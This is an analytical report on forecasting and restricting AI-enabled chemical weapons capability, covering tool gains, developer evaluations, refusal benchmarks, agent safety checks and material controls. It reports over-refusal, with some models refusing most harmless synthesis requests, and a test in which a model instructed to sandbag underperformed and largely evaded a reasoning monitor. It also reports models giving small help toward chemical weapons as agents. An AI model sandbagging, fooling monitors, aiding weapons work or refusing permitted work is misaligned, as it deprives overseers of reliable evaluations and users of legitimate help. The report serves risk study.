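The PHREEQC experiments are the best test of whether better models make old software more useful, because every model used the same simulator. When the models read its output through a table of contents, the simulator raised GPT-5.1's score by 15 points, GPT-5.2's by 26.5 and GPT-5.4's by 45.5. Part of that growth comes from lower scores without tools, but the score with the simulator also rose, from 54% for GPT-5.1 to 72.5% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was better at using the software even though it was no better at answering without it, so skill with tools can grow separately from tool-free skill. Among Crucible's models, however, those with higher tool-free scores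 tended to gain more from tools.

The best measure to track therefore depends on the task. For problems that one tool call can answer, such as predicting a product, the accuracy of the best predictor and the amount of experimental data available to train it matter most. For problems that need many calls, the most useful measure is the success rate of current agents with a fixed set of tools. Scores on reading chemical structures will add little to forecasts because the best models are already near the maximum.

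### Tools measured in training compute

Progress in models and progress in tools come in different units, which makes them hard to combine in one forecast. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses a tool, or any other improvement made after a model's initial training, as the extra computing power that would have produced the same benefit during training. The calculation has four steps:

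1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, without the tool.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the tool.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the tool would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, *C*′/*C*.

With its tools, the 6.7-billion-parameter Toolformer outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date-related questions. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tools on those questions is equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Teaching the smaller model to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute. On a different set of questions, Toolformer beat a model that had taken seven times as much compute to train, so the demonstrated gain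 there is only sevenfold.

This unit appeals to forecasters mainly because it can convert a tool's benefit into years of compute growth. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, a gain of 20 would equal log 20 / log 4, or about 2.2 years of growth. The comparison is rough because extra training usually helps with many tasks, while a calculator helps with few. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other groups' experiments, and they express little confidence in any single estimate.

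They did not calculate a figure for chemistry. They include Coscientist among their examples of agents, but argue that the measure can't capture an entirely new ability such as synthesising a compound. Training can't replace laboratory equipment, so *C*′ doesn't exist for that ability. The experiments on chemistry agents described above also give their results as scores, not in this unit.

Crucible's results show what such a calculation would involve. GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.153 without tools and 0.306 with them, while the larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.194 without tools. The small model with tools beat the large one without, so the compute-equivalent gain must be greater than the ratio of their training compute. To go beyond this lower bound, one can assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, as Davidson and colleagues do for some of their examples. Suppose that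 the larger model took ten times as much compute. Tenfold compute then adds 0.041, tools add 0.153, and the gain is

10^(0.153/0.041) ≈ 5,400.

That figure is far too uncertain to use. If the true difference between the two models were 0.061 instead of 0.041, the figure would be about 320, and a difference of 0.021 would make it about 19 million. The calculation extends a line to nearly four times the distance between its only two points. It also assumes that developers trained both models as efficiently as possible and that the models differ in no other way.

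Compute-equivalent gain can mislead in other ways too. Without the simulator, GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.1 on the PHREEQC questions, so there is no upward trend to extend when estimating how much compute would match the simulator's benefit. When a model already scores 96%, a tool can add only four points, but that gain could equal an enormous amount of compute if further training had almost stopped helping. The measure is therefore useful for chemistry questions that models answer better as they get larger, and much less useful for simulation and laboratory work.

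Davidson and colleagues also conclude that few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but many can add tools to one. A forecast based only on what developers build into their own products may therefore miss improvements that other people make after a model's release. This applies to chemistry even without an estimate of how much tools help there.

### What developers test

Much of the public evidence about dangerous chemical capability comes from the tests that developers publish with new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight model developer Reflection, describes a typical one, WMDP-Chem. It is the chemistry part of a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and has 408 four-option multiple-choice questions. They cover background knowledge related to misuse, and the benchmark's makers left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish.

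In this test, Reflection gives the model a question and four options, calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A to D as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable letter as its answer. The model has no tools and cannot write out any reasoning first. Beam scored 62.4%, and the models that Reflection compared ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. After the same correction for lucky guesses as on the PHREEQC questions, the scores are about 50% for Beam and about 71% for the top model, GLM-5.3.

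Reflection cautions that a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model can make or use chemical weapons. The test doesn't measure whether a model would help a user who asked, or whether it could combine its knowledge over several steps. Reflection still uses the score, along with an outside assessment and refusal tests, to rate Beam's chemical risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open-weight models. This rating is a poor basis for forecasts because each new model could be only slightly better than the last and earn the same rating while the field advanced.

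Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by July 2025. For chemistry, the lab tested the models' hazardous knowledge and reasoning, and whether they refused inappropriate requests. For biology, it also tested whether they could find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in its "yellow zone", where developers should strengthen their precautions and control deployment. It said a firmer conclusion would require a detailed analysis of how someone might misuse the models.

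OpenAI relies on biology even more heavily. It rates biological and chemical capability as one category and uses biology tests as indicators for the whole category because biological threats could be more severe. Four tests inform the High rating, and the table shows GPT-6 Astra's percentage scores on them. OpenAI also calculates an upper estimate by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold based on experts |
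|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Mistakes in published procedures | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

People's main role was to set the thresholds. For example, 12 PhD-level scientists answered the questions on unpublished procedures, and the threshold is the score that would put someone in the top fifth. OpenAI also draws on earlier studies in which people did laboratory work with a model's help.

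Tests for the higher "Critical" rating give the model tools. The rating concerns whether a model can help experts create new threats or complete the whole process without people. In one test, the model used Python, web search and 5,000 measured examples to predict how well variants of a virus shell would assemble. GPT-6 Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the measurements, while a simple baseline that used an existing protein model without an agent reached 0.288. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so the new model did no better than its predecessor with the same data and tools.

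The pattern continued in OpenAI's later releases. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups the tests behind its biological and chemical rating under headings for High and Critical biological capabilities. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, includes medicinal chemistry among its evaluations of beneficial uses, but all eight tests it lists for biological and chemical risk concern biology. Connecting a language model to a much better synthesis planner could greatly improve its performance in chemistry without changing its score on any of these tests.

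Anthropic also judges chemical and biological risk together. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making weapons that already exist. Anthropic considers Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model overall, to offer only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. The two ratings follow general capability, as one would expect if the language model, rather than its tools, limits what an agent can do. But each rating covers both sciences, so the ratings are little help in determining whether chemistry advanced separately.

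Broad ratings also stop showing progress once a model has passed the threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models have the same High rating for biology and chemistry that OpenAI gave its web-browsing agent 16 months earlier. Chemistry scores rose considerably in that time.

Readers who want more detail than a rating depend on what each developer chooses to disclose. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting framework called STREAM. Forecasters most need to know which tools the model had, how long it could work, how the developer treated refusals and who set the human baseline. Without these details, they can't tell whether a difference in score between models comes from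 the models or from a change in the test.

### Do these tests understate or overstate the risk?

Tool-free tests may understate the risk, because someone with an open-weight model can connect it to chemistry software and let it reason for as long as necessary. Claude Opus 4.6's score on the PHREEQC questions doubled when it had the simulator, and o3-mini named almost three times as many molecules correctly at high effort as at low effort. A test scored only on the model's most probable answer letter would miss both improvements. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more ability. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers allow for this with a safety buffer, adding protections before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous.

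Refusals can also hide ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on OpenAI's test of hands-on knowledge, below the experts' 80%, but it refused some questions. It might have reached 90% if it had answered all of those correctly, so its score without refusals would be somewhere between 63.3% and 90%.

A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on questions from WMDP, the benchmark that contains WMDP-Chem, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. However, the model was following instructions, so these results aren't evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted.

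The opposing argument is that knowledge tests overstate the risk, because knowing an answer is a small part of making a chemical. A person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and has to recognise when something goes wrong. OpenAI expects practical laboratory skill to be one of the main obstacles for novices, so its tests for the High capability threshold concentrate on troubleshooting.

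A trial in the Beam report gives this argument some support, although it concerned biology. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and an expert scored the plans. Kimi K3 had scored 59.3% on a molecular biology test where a score of 33% beats the median expert. Yet eight of the ten people who used it scored zero, as did nine of the ten who used Beam. The participants couldn't turn the models' knowledge into a workable plan.

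The trial doesn't establish much more than that. Kimi's group averaged 6.6 points and Beam's 0.4, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total. If the success rates were 10% and 20%, a trial would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reflection also had no group working without AI, so the trial compared two models rather than measuring uplift, the improvement over what people could do with other resources. The participants used the models as advisers, and an agent that ran the software itself might have depended less on their skill.

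Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of the process. Suppose that *h* is the probability that a person can get the materials and carry out a correct plan. The overall success rate is then

*u* × *a* × *h*.

A tool-free test can underestimate *u* × *a*, the chance of getting a correct plan, and still make overall success, *u* × *a* × *h*, look more likely than it is if *h* is small. If *h* is 0.05, an agent that improves from 40% to 80% at planning raises overall success from 2% to 4%. This is a small change in percentage points, but it doubles the expected number of successes over many attempts.

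The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether *h* will stay small. A model that knows more chemistry doesn't make materials easier to obtain, but it might make practical skill easier to acquire if it can diagnose a failed experiment from a description or a photograph. Laboratory robots could also replace some of that skill. AISI has found that leading models already outperform PhD-level experts at chemistry troubleshooting from written descriptions, while models remain far behind chemists at locating the right part of a piece of equipment in an image. Forecasts of misuse should track these practical abilities separately from scores on planning or knowledge.

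### An evaluation that would inform a forecast

A useful evaluation would test old and new models, each with old and new tools, on the same tasks. To make the results safe to publish, the tasks could use harmless compounds that require about as much planning, calculation and laboratory work as the problems of concern. The table gives invented percentages for such a test.

| Model | No tools | 2024 tools | 2026 tools |
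|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 2026 model | 35 | 70 | 85 |

In this example, the 2024 tools add 20 points to the older model and 35 to the newer one, so the same software helps the newer model more. Updating the tools adds another 10 points to the older model and 15 to the newer one. The two models would score about the same in each column that includes tools if tools set the limit, and scores would hardly change along each row if the model did. Separate grids for reading structures, predicting reactions, running simulations and planning syntheses would show which tasks' scores had changed.

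The tasks should include unpublished results, as SynthBench does. Some newer biology tests do too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. Another had GPT-6.2 Astra plan and carry out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms. In a chemistry equivalent, an agent could plan the synthesis of a harmless new compound, and chemists could then attempt it.

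The evaluation would also need human participants to measure uplift. One group would work with ordinary web search and chemistry software, a second would also have a language model, and a third would have an agent connected to the same software. Comparing the second group with the first would measure how much the model helps, and comparing the third with the second would measure how much it helps to let the model run the tools. Each group should include both novices and trained chemists, because an agent may help one far more than the other. Participants would write a plan and then try to make the harmless compound under supervision. Evaluators would score the plan separately from the amount and purity of the product. Good plans but little product would show that practical skill was the obstacle.

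The developers would need to supply a version of the model without refusals, since the effect of restrictions (*What can restricting models, tools or materials achieve?*) is a separate question from what the model can do. They should also give every agent the same budget of time and money, and report results at several budgets. An agent that needs a thousand dollars of computing to succeed may become affordable within a year, a change that is easier to predict than the arrival of a new ability.

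Repeating the test with each generation of models would also let forecasters check their methods. Before testing each new model, they could record three predictions, based on trends in chemistry software, the model's general scores, and both combined. After several generations, they would know which method had the smallest errors on each kind of task.

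## What can restricting models, tools or materials achieve?

To misuse chemistry, a person needs a correct plan and the means to carry it out. Their chance of success is *u* × *a* × *h*, where *u* is the chance that a model uses its tools properly for them, *a* is the chance that the tools give the right answer, and *h* is the chance that the person can carry out the plan. Refusals reduce *u*, limits on software reduce *a*, and controls on materials reduce *h*. Halving any one of the three halves the overall chance of success.

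That calculation assumes that nobody can find a substitute. If people can, the value of a restriction depends on the best alternative that remains. In an invented example, *u* is 0.9 for the best hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, and 0.7 for the best open-weight model. Even if the hosted model refused every dangerous request, people could switch to the open-weight model, and the chance of success would fall by only 22%. Controls that cut *h* from 0.05 to 0.01 would lower it by 80% whichever model people used.

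| Point of control | Who can act | If the capability is in the model | If the capability is in the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Database owners and developers | Removes facts the model would have memorised | Weakens learned predictors, but not exact calculations |
| Model weights | Model developers | Keeps the strongest models under their developers' control | Does little, because weaker models can run the tools |
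| Refusals and filters | Developers of hosted models | Works until open-weight models catch up | Does little, for the same reason |
| Checks inside an agent | The agent's developers | Does little, because the model can answer outside the agent | Limits that agent only |
| Hosted planners and remote laboratories | Their operators | Laboratory limits still work, but planner limits do little | Works if no public software does the same job |
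| Materials | Governments and suppliers | Works | Works |

### Training data and weights

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons came from an experiment with a molecule generator, not a language model. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins describes the experiment, which he published with Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi in 2022. His company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had a generator called MegaSyn that normally avoided compounds it predicted to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on arms control, the team set it to favor them instead. In less than six hours, MegaSyn produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

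According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the team needed only some programming, open data and a 2015 Mac. Refusals by language models would do nothing to prevent this kind of misuse. However, the team made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only predicted. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that making such compounds takes expertise, controlled starting materials and specialised equipment that most people outside governments don't have.

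Campbell, Herington and White (2023), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, looked for a way to share chemical data without enabling this. Simply leaving out the dangerous compounds might not be enough, because a model can extrapolate from the rest. They proposed adding random noise to the sensitive part of a dataset, so that any model trained on it would predict badly there and well elsewhere. For a prediction *f* and a true value *y*, the expected squared error has two parts:

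expected error = (average *f* − *y*)² + variance of *f*.

The expected squared error of a prediction is the square of its bias plus its variance, which measures how much the prediction changes from one training run to another. If the true value is 6 and the predictions average 4 with a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. Noise in the measured values mainly increases the variance. Noise in the descriptions of the molecules also adds bias, because it flattens the relationship the model learns and pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. This bias is more useful than the added variance because the most dangerous compounds have extreme values.

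The method worked on a simple curve fitted to 25 points and on a small neural network with artificial data. In the network, noise in the inputs caused larger errors in the sensitive region than leaving the data out. Campbell and colleagues' most realistic test used measurements of a harmless property, how strongly molecules prefer oil to water. They also found that simply omitting the sensitive data often made predictions unreliable enough, which weakens the case for the more complicated method.

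Censoring toxicity data or adding noise to it would make work harder for legitimate chemists, who use the data to keep dangerous compounds out of drugs and consumer products. Censoring also can't undo the release of data that is already public. *Assay2Mol* (2025), which presents a drug-design system that uses language models, notes that PubChem contains toxicity measurements that could guide many existing generators towards harmful molecules, and therefore describes the risk as shared by a broad class of models. Noise would be most useful for new measurements that a company or laboratory has not yet released.

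For language models, the equivalent is to filter the training text or make a trained model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. This should work better for experimental facts, which a model can rarely recover by reasoning, than for general skills. A model that could not read structures or balance equations would be useless to chemists. Alampara and colleagues add that unlearning can damage a model's other abilities. They also point out that danger depends on context, since even household bleach is hazardous in some combinations. An agent with web search might also retrieve whatever the developer removed, as Coscientist did with facts GPT-4 lacked, so filtering protects most when the agent's tools can't supply the information either.

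Most other safeguards can last only if the developer keeps control of the weights, the model's trained parameters. In its history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes security plans from 2024 under which several people would have to approve any access to the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back, and the filters on its servers don't apply to copies run elsewhere. For open-weight models, Campbell and colleagues mention "self-destructing" models, which would resist further training on harmful tasks. They warn that this approach wouldn't stop someone from building a separate model, since useful chemistry models can be small enough to train on consumer hardware.

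Publishing weights also greatly benefits legitimate research. Crucible compared 14 models, all of them open-weight, and a company with confidential molecules can run such a model without sending its data to anyone else.

### Refusals and output filters

Developers of hosted models can train them to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate models that check the user's prompt and the answer. Anthropic's 2024 plan was to vary access by user, run classifiers during the conversation, examine suspicious exchanges more closely afterwards, and respond quickly when someone found a way past these safeguards. The later checks matter because a person can rephrase a refused request, and misuse may be easier to recognise across many requests than in one.

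SynthRefusal, the third part of onepot-Bench 0, measures refusals directly. Wang and colleagues asked models how to make 282 compounds, of which 50 were harmless and 232 were controlled or hazardous (chemical weapons, explosives, poisons, legally controlled drugs and substances banned in sport). They presented each compound in up to four notations. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused at high reasoning effort, except for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which ran at its default setting. It leaves out cases in which the model failed to identify the compound or revealed relevant chemistry before stopping.

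| Model | Harmless compounds refused | Controlled or hazardous compounds refused |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 96 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39 | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-Rosalind | 2 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 0 |

A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, so Wang and colleagues combined the two kinds of request in an index:

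index = √(share of harmless requests answered × share of controlled requests refused).

The index is the geometric mean of the share of harmless requests a model answers and the share of harmful requests it refuses, counting only requests written in SMILES. Muse Spark, made by Meta, answered about 5% of the harmless requests and refused nearly all the harmful ones, so it scored roughly √(0.05 × 1), or 22%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored close to zero because it refused almost none of the harmful requests. GPT-5.5 scored highest at about 85%, just ahead of Fable 5 at 84%.

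The ranking changed on a second set of 201 designer drugs, many of which are close chemical relatives of controlled substances. GPT-5.5's index fell to 67%, while Fable 5's fell only to 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 may mostly recognise well-known molecules instead of judging what an unfamiliar one could do. If so, its refusals would tend to miss unfamiliar molecules, just as a printed list misses substances that aren't on it.

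SynthRefusal doesn't measure how much danger the answers add. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the chemistry was correct, and many of the compounds have legitimate uses in medicine or research. Opus 5's refusal rate of 33%, which looks low for a model that Anthropic treats as able to help with existing chemical or biological weapons, is an average over all five groups. It refused most often for chemical weapons. Refusals can also come too late. In 22% of its responses about controlled compounds, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped only after revealing some relevant chemistry.

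Restricting models can hinder chemists' harmless work, most clearly with Fable 5, which refused 39% of the harmless syntheses and, in ChemAbacus, some questions only about a molecule's properties. Anthropic acknowledged when it released the model that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. If a hosted model refuses their work, chemists may switch to an open-weight model, which gives the developer less chance to notice misuse.

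Developers reduce this drawback by giving approved users a less restricted version. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, refuses few requests because OpenAI limits who can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes a similar arrangement. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations, including some in the life sciences. This works well for established laboratories, but students and small companies may find it harder to prove they are legitimate.

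Filters also work only while they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, the company's blocking classifiers did not act on conversations with about 50,000 contractors who helped train and test its models. The same setting turned off the logs that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and its staff read 62 flagged ones that could not be attributed to its own teams or to deliberate safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

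A model that refuses a direct question may still help when it acts as an agent and is given the work as a series of computer tasks. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer, and that in a few cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. SynthRefusal tests single requests, so its scores may not predict how the same models behave as agents.

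### Checks inside an agent

ChemCrow's developers put the checks among the tools. When a user asks for a synthesis, the agent automatically compares the molecule with the lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls. If the molecule is on a list, ChemCrow stops. If it isn't, the program measures how closely it resembles each listed compound, using the Tanimoto similarity:

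similarity = shared features / (features of A + features of B − shared features).

If one molecule has 40 structural features, another has 30, and they share 20, their similarity is 20/50, or 0.4. ChemCrow warns the user when the similarity is above 0.35. A lower threshold catches more dangerous compounds but also flags more harmless ones, and structural similarity is only a rough guide to toxicity. A separate tool checks whether PubChem classes the molecule as explosive.

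These checks don't depend on GPT-4's judgement, so they are more predictable than its refusals. They protect well-meaning users from accidents and stop casual misuse of that copy of the agent. They can't do much more, because anyone who assembles a different agent can leave them out. Alampara and colleagues also criticise the checks as reactive, because they examine a request after it arrives and aren't part of the underlying model.

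Bran and colleagues argue that ChemCrow doesn't need extensive safeguards because its open-source tools pose similar risks on their own, unless someone connects tools with notable new risks. This argument is strong for a trained chemist, who could run the tools without an agent, but weaker for a novice, and the same paper presents ChemCrow as a way to lower the barrier for non-experts. In the formula, ChemCrow leaves *a* unchanged but may raise *u* considerably for someone who couldn't have used the tools alone.

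Not all of ChemCrow's tools were open source. IBM's synthesis planner required registration and its robotic laboratory was proprietary, so IBM could restrict the most powerful parts of ChemCrow even though the agent's own code was public.

Boiko and colleagues, who developed Coscientist, restricted the scaffold instead. They said they would release their full data, code and prompts only after the United States had developed regulations for AI and its scientific uses. They let the journal's reviewers try the system and published a simpler version. But they also wrote that other people could reproduce the results with existing software for building agents. If so, withholding the code could delay misuse only briefly, since GPT-4, web search and Python were all available to the public. The restriction also made it harder for other researchers to test the system themselves.

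Ekins and his co-authors had faced a similar decision about MegaSyn. They left some details out of their paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. Ekins now asks whether they should have done the work at all, although publishing it brought invitations to advise the White House and arms-control bodies. Withholding details of a method is most useful when others would struggle to rediscover it, and they would have had little trouble doing so for either system.

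### Planning services and remote laboratories

The operator of a hosted planner can require users to register, check their target molecules against a list and suspend suspicious accounts. Ekins later recommended waiting lists and access through a controlled online interface. These measures reduce *a* only if no equally good planner is available elsewhere, but AiZynthFinder is open source. Training can also build some of this software's ability into a model's weights, as it did for ether0. As that becomes more common, restrictions on planning software will achieve less.

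Screening can burden legitimate users even when it rarely blocks anyone. A drug company may not want an outside service to record its unpublished molecules, and might prefer weaker software that runs on its own computers. Long delays would also make it pointless to use an agent that calls a planner many times an hour.

Remote laboratories are harder to replace than software, which users can download. The operator sees the whole procedure and supplies many of the materials, so it can check an order whether a language model, planning software or a person wrote the plan. ChemCrow asked its user for permission before starting a synthesis, which protects against the agent's mistakes but not against a malicious user, while a check by the laboratory's own staff protects against both. Bran and colleagues say that people already review work closely on automated chemistry platforms.

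More automation could weaken that protection if operators remove human review to save time. Alampara and colleagues also warn that attackers could take control of a poorly secured laboratory over the internet. Reviewing unusual targets would delay some legitimate orders, but most orders are for ordinary compounds that staff or software could approve quickly. Checks at remote laboratories also don't affect someone who has their own laboratory.

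### Controlled materials

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons. It sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 has the strictest limits and covers weapons and closely related compounds with few or no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those with large-scale industrial uses. Governments must declare relevant activities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects facilities.

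The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for a prohibited purpose, whether or not its schedules list it, so the ban would cover a new molecule from a program such as MegaSyn. But suppliers, customs officers and software such as ChemCrow's safety check need a list of names or structures to check against, and new agents can be added late. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in England. Such delays matter more when a generator can propose thousands of new compounds, at least if those compounds can be made.

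Controls on materials work the same way whether the capability comes from a model or from its tools. According to Alampara and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI have stressed that controlling the supply of chemicals remains crucial as knowledge becomes easier to obtain. These controls burden chemists with paperwork and delays, and sometimes deprive them of a useful reagent. The burden rises steeply if governments extend the lists of controlled chemicals to common industrial ones, since most of their buyers are legitimate.

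The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no limits on AI models, but it forbids states from helping anyone in any way to make chemical weapons and requires them to apply its bans to people under their control. The OPCW's work on AI has been mainly advisory. Ekins records an invitation to a workshop on AI in chemistry that the OPCW and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry held in The Hague in June 2022. The OPCW held a global conference in Morocco on AI in October 2024, and its scientific advisers later formed a temporary working group on the subject. AI could also help the OPCW, for example by identifying unlisted compounds that deserve attention.

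### Rules for model developers

Governments have so far left developers to set most chemical-risk thresholds. Anthropic has two. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain.

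According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed to classifiers, access controls and security measures at these thresholds whatever its competitors do. But it can change the thresholds, and in May 2026 it revised the one for new weapons, which had covered models that could "significantly help" the people concerned. The Next Web reports that the new version covers only models that "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, and that Anthropic's models might meet the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic says the revision tracks the danger more closely. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, the outside group MCNAIR called for new tests and independent risk assessments. Outside assessors would be especially useful where a company interprets a threshold it wrote itself.

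The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts some outside pressure on developers, who can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, set their own limits for acceptable risk and report serious incidents. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both this code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

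These rules concentrate on large general models. As adopted, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventh of the threshold. Yet ChemDiffAgent, a model of that size, ran chemistry tools about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 on some tasks. The code wouldn't cover MegaSyn because it isn't a general-purpose model.

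Alampara and colleagues propose filling this gap with rules for a narrow class of "advanced chemical models", such as those trained on sensitive data that isn't widely available. These rules would exempt most academic work. But MegaSyn was trained on a public database, so a rule based only on sensitive data would miss the best-known example. A rule based on what a model can do would cover it, though someone would then have to test many small research models.

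### Models or materials first?

The case for restricting models is that a few companies control the strongest ones, and each company can apply a safeguard to all its users. One safeguard can cover planning, calculation and troubleshooting, whereas each tool needs its own check. Limits on chemistry software will also become somewhat less effective as models learn to do more without tools, which will make limits on models more important.

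Supporters of tool and material controls reply that open-weight models are already close on many basic skills. On ChemAbacus, Kimi K2.6 scored 88.8% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 85.6%, compared with 95.9% for Claude Opus 5. Tools can make up some of the difference. Refusals by hosted models don't affect someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Whatever model people use, they still have to obtain materials and do the physical work.

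Even a temporary lead can be worth protecting because it gives governments and laboratories time to improve other controls. The lead may be larger on tasks that need many tool calls than on simple questions. But small models trained for such tasks can catch up, as ChemDiffAgent did, so the lead may be brief wherever someone has suitable training data.

Material controls have failed even without AI. Campbell and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Alampara and colleagues report that safety testers have also got around practical barriers of this kind. Better troubleshooting by models could also raise *h*. Supporters of material controls can answer that these are reasons to strengthen the controls, which would also protect against people who don't use AI.

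Combining model refusals with material controls is safer than using either alone, but probably by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If refusals stopped half of all attempts and material controls independently stopped 90%, 5% would get through. But the two barriers are probably not independent. Campbell and colleagues distinguish between ordinary people with few resources, committed small groups, and states. Refusals mainly stop ordinary people, most of whom would fail in the laboratory anyway. A state can build its own models and obtain its own materials, so neither barrier is likely to stop it.

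Refusals therefore add the most protection against people who could do the laboratory work but couldn't plan it without a strong model. Nobody has measured how large that group is. If most people with the practical skill can already plan a synthesis, or can get the plan from an open-weight model with tools, the inconvenience to legitimate chemists of further limits on hosted models would outweigh the gain in safety. The limits would justify considerable inconvenience if many skilled people lack only the plan.
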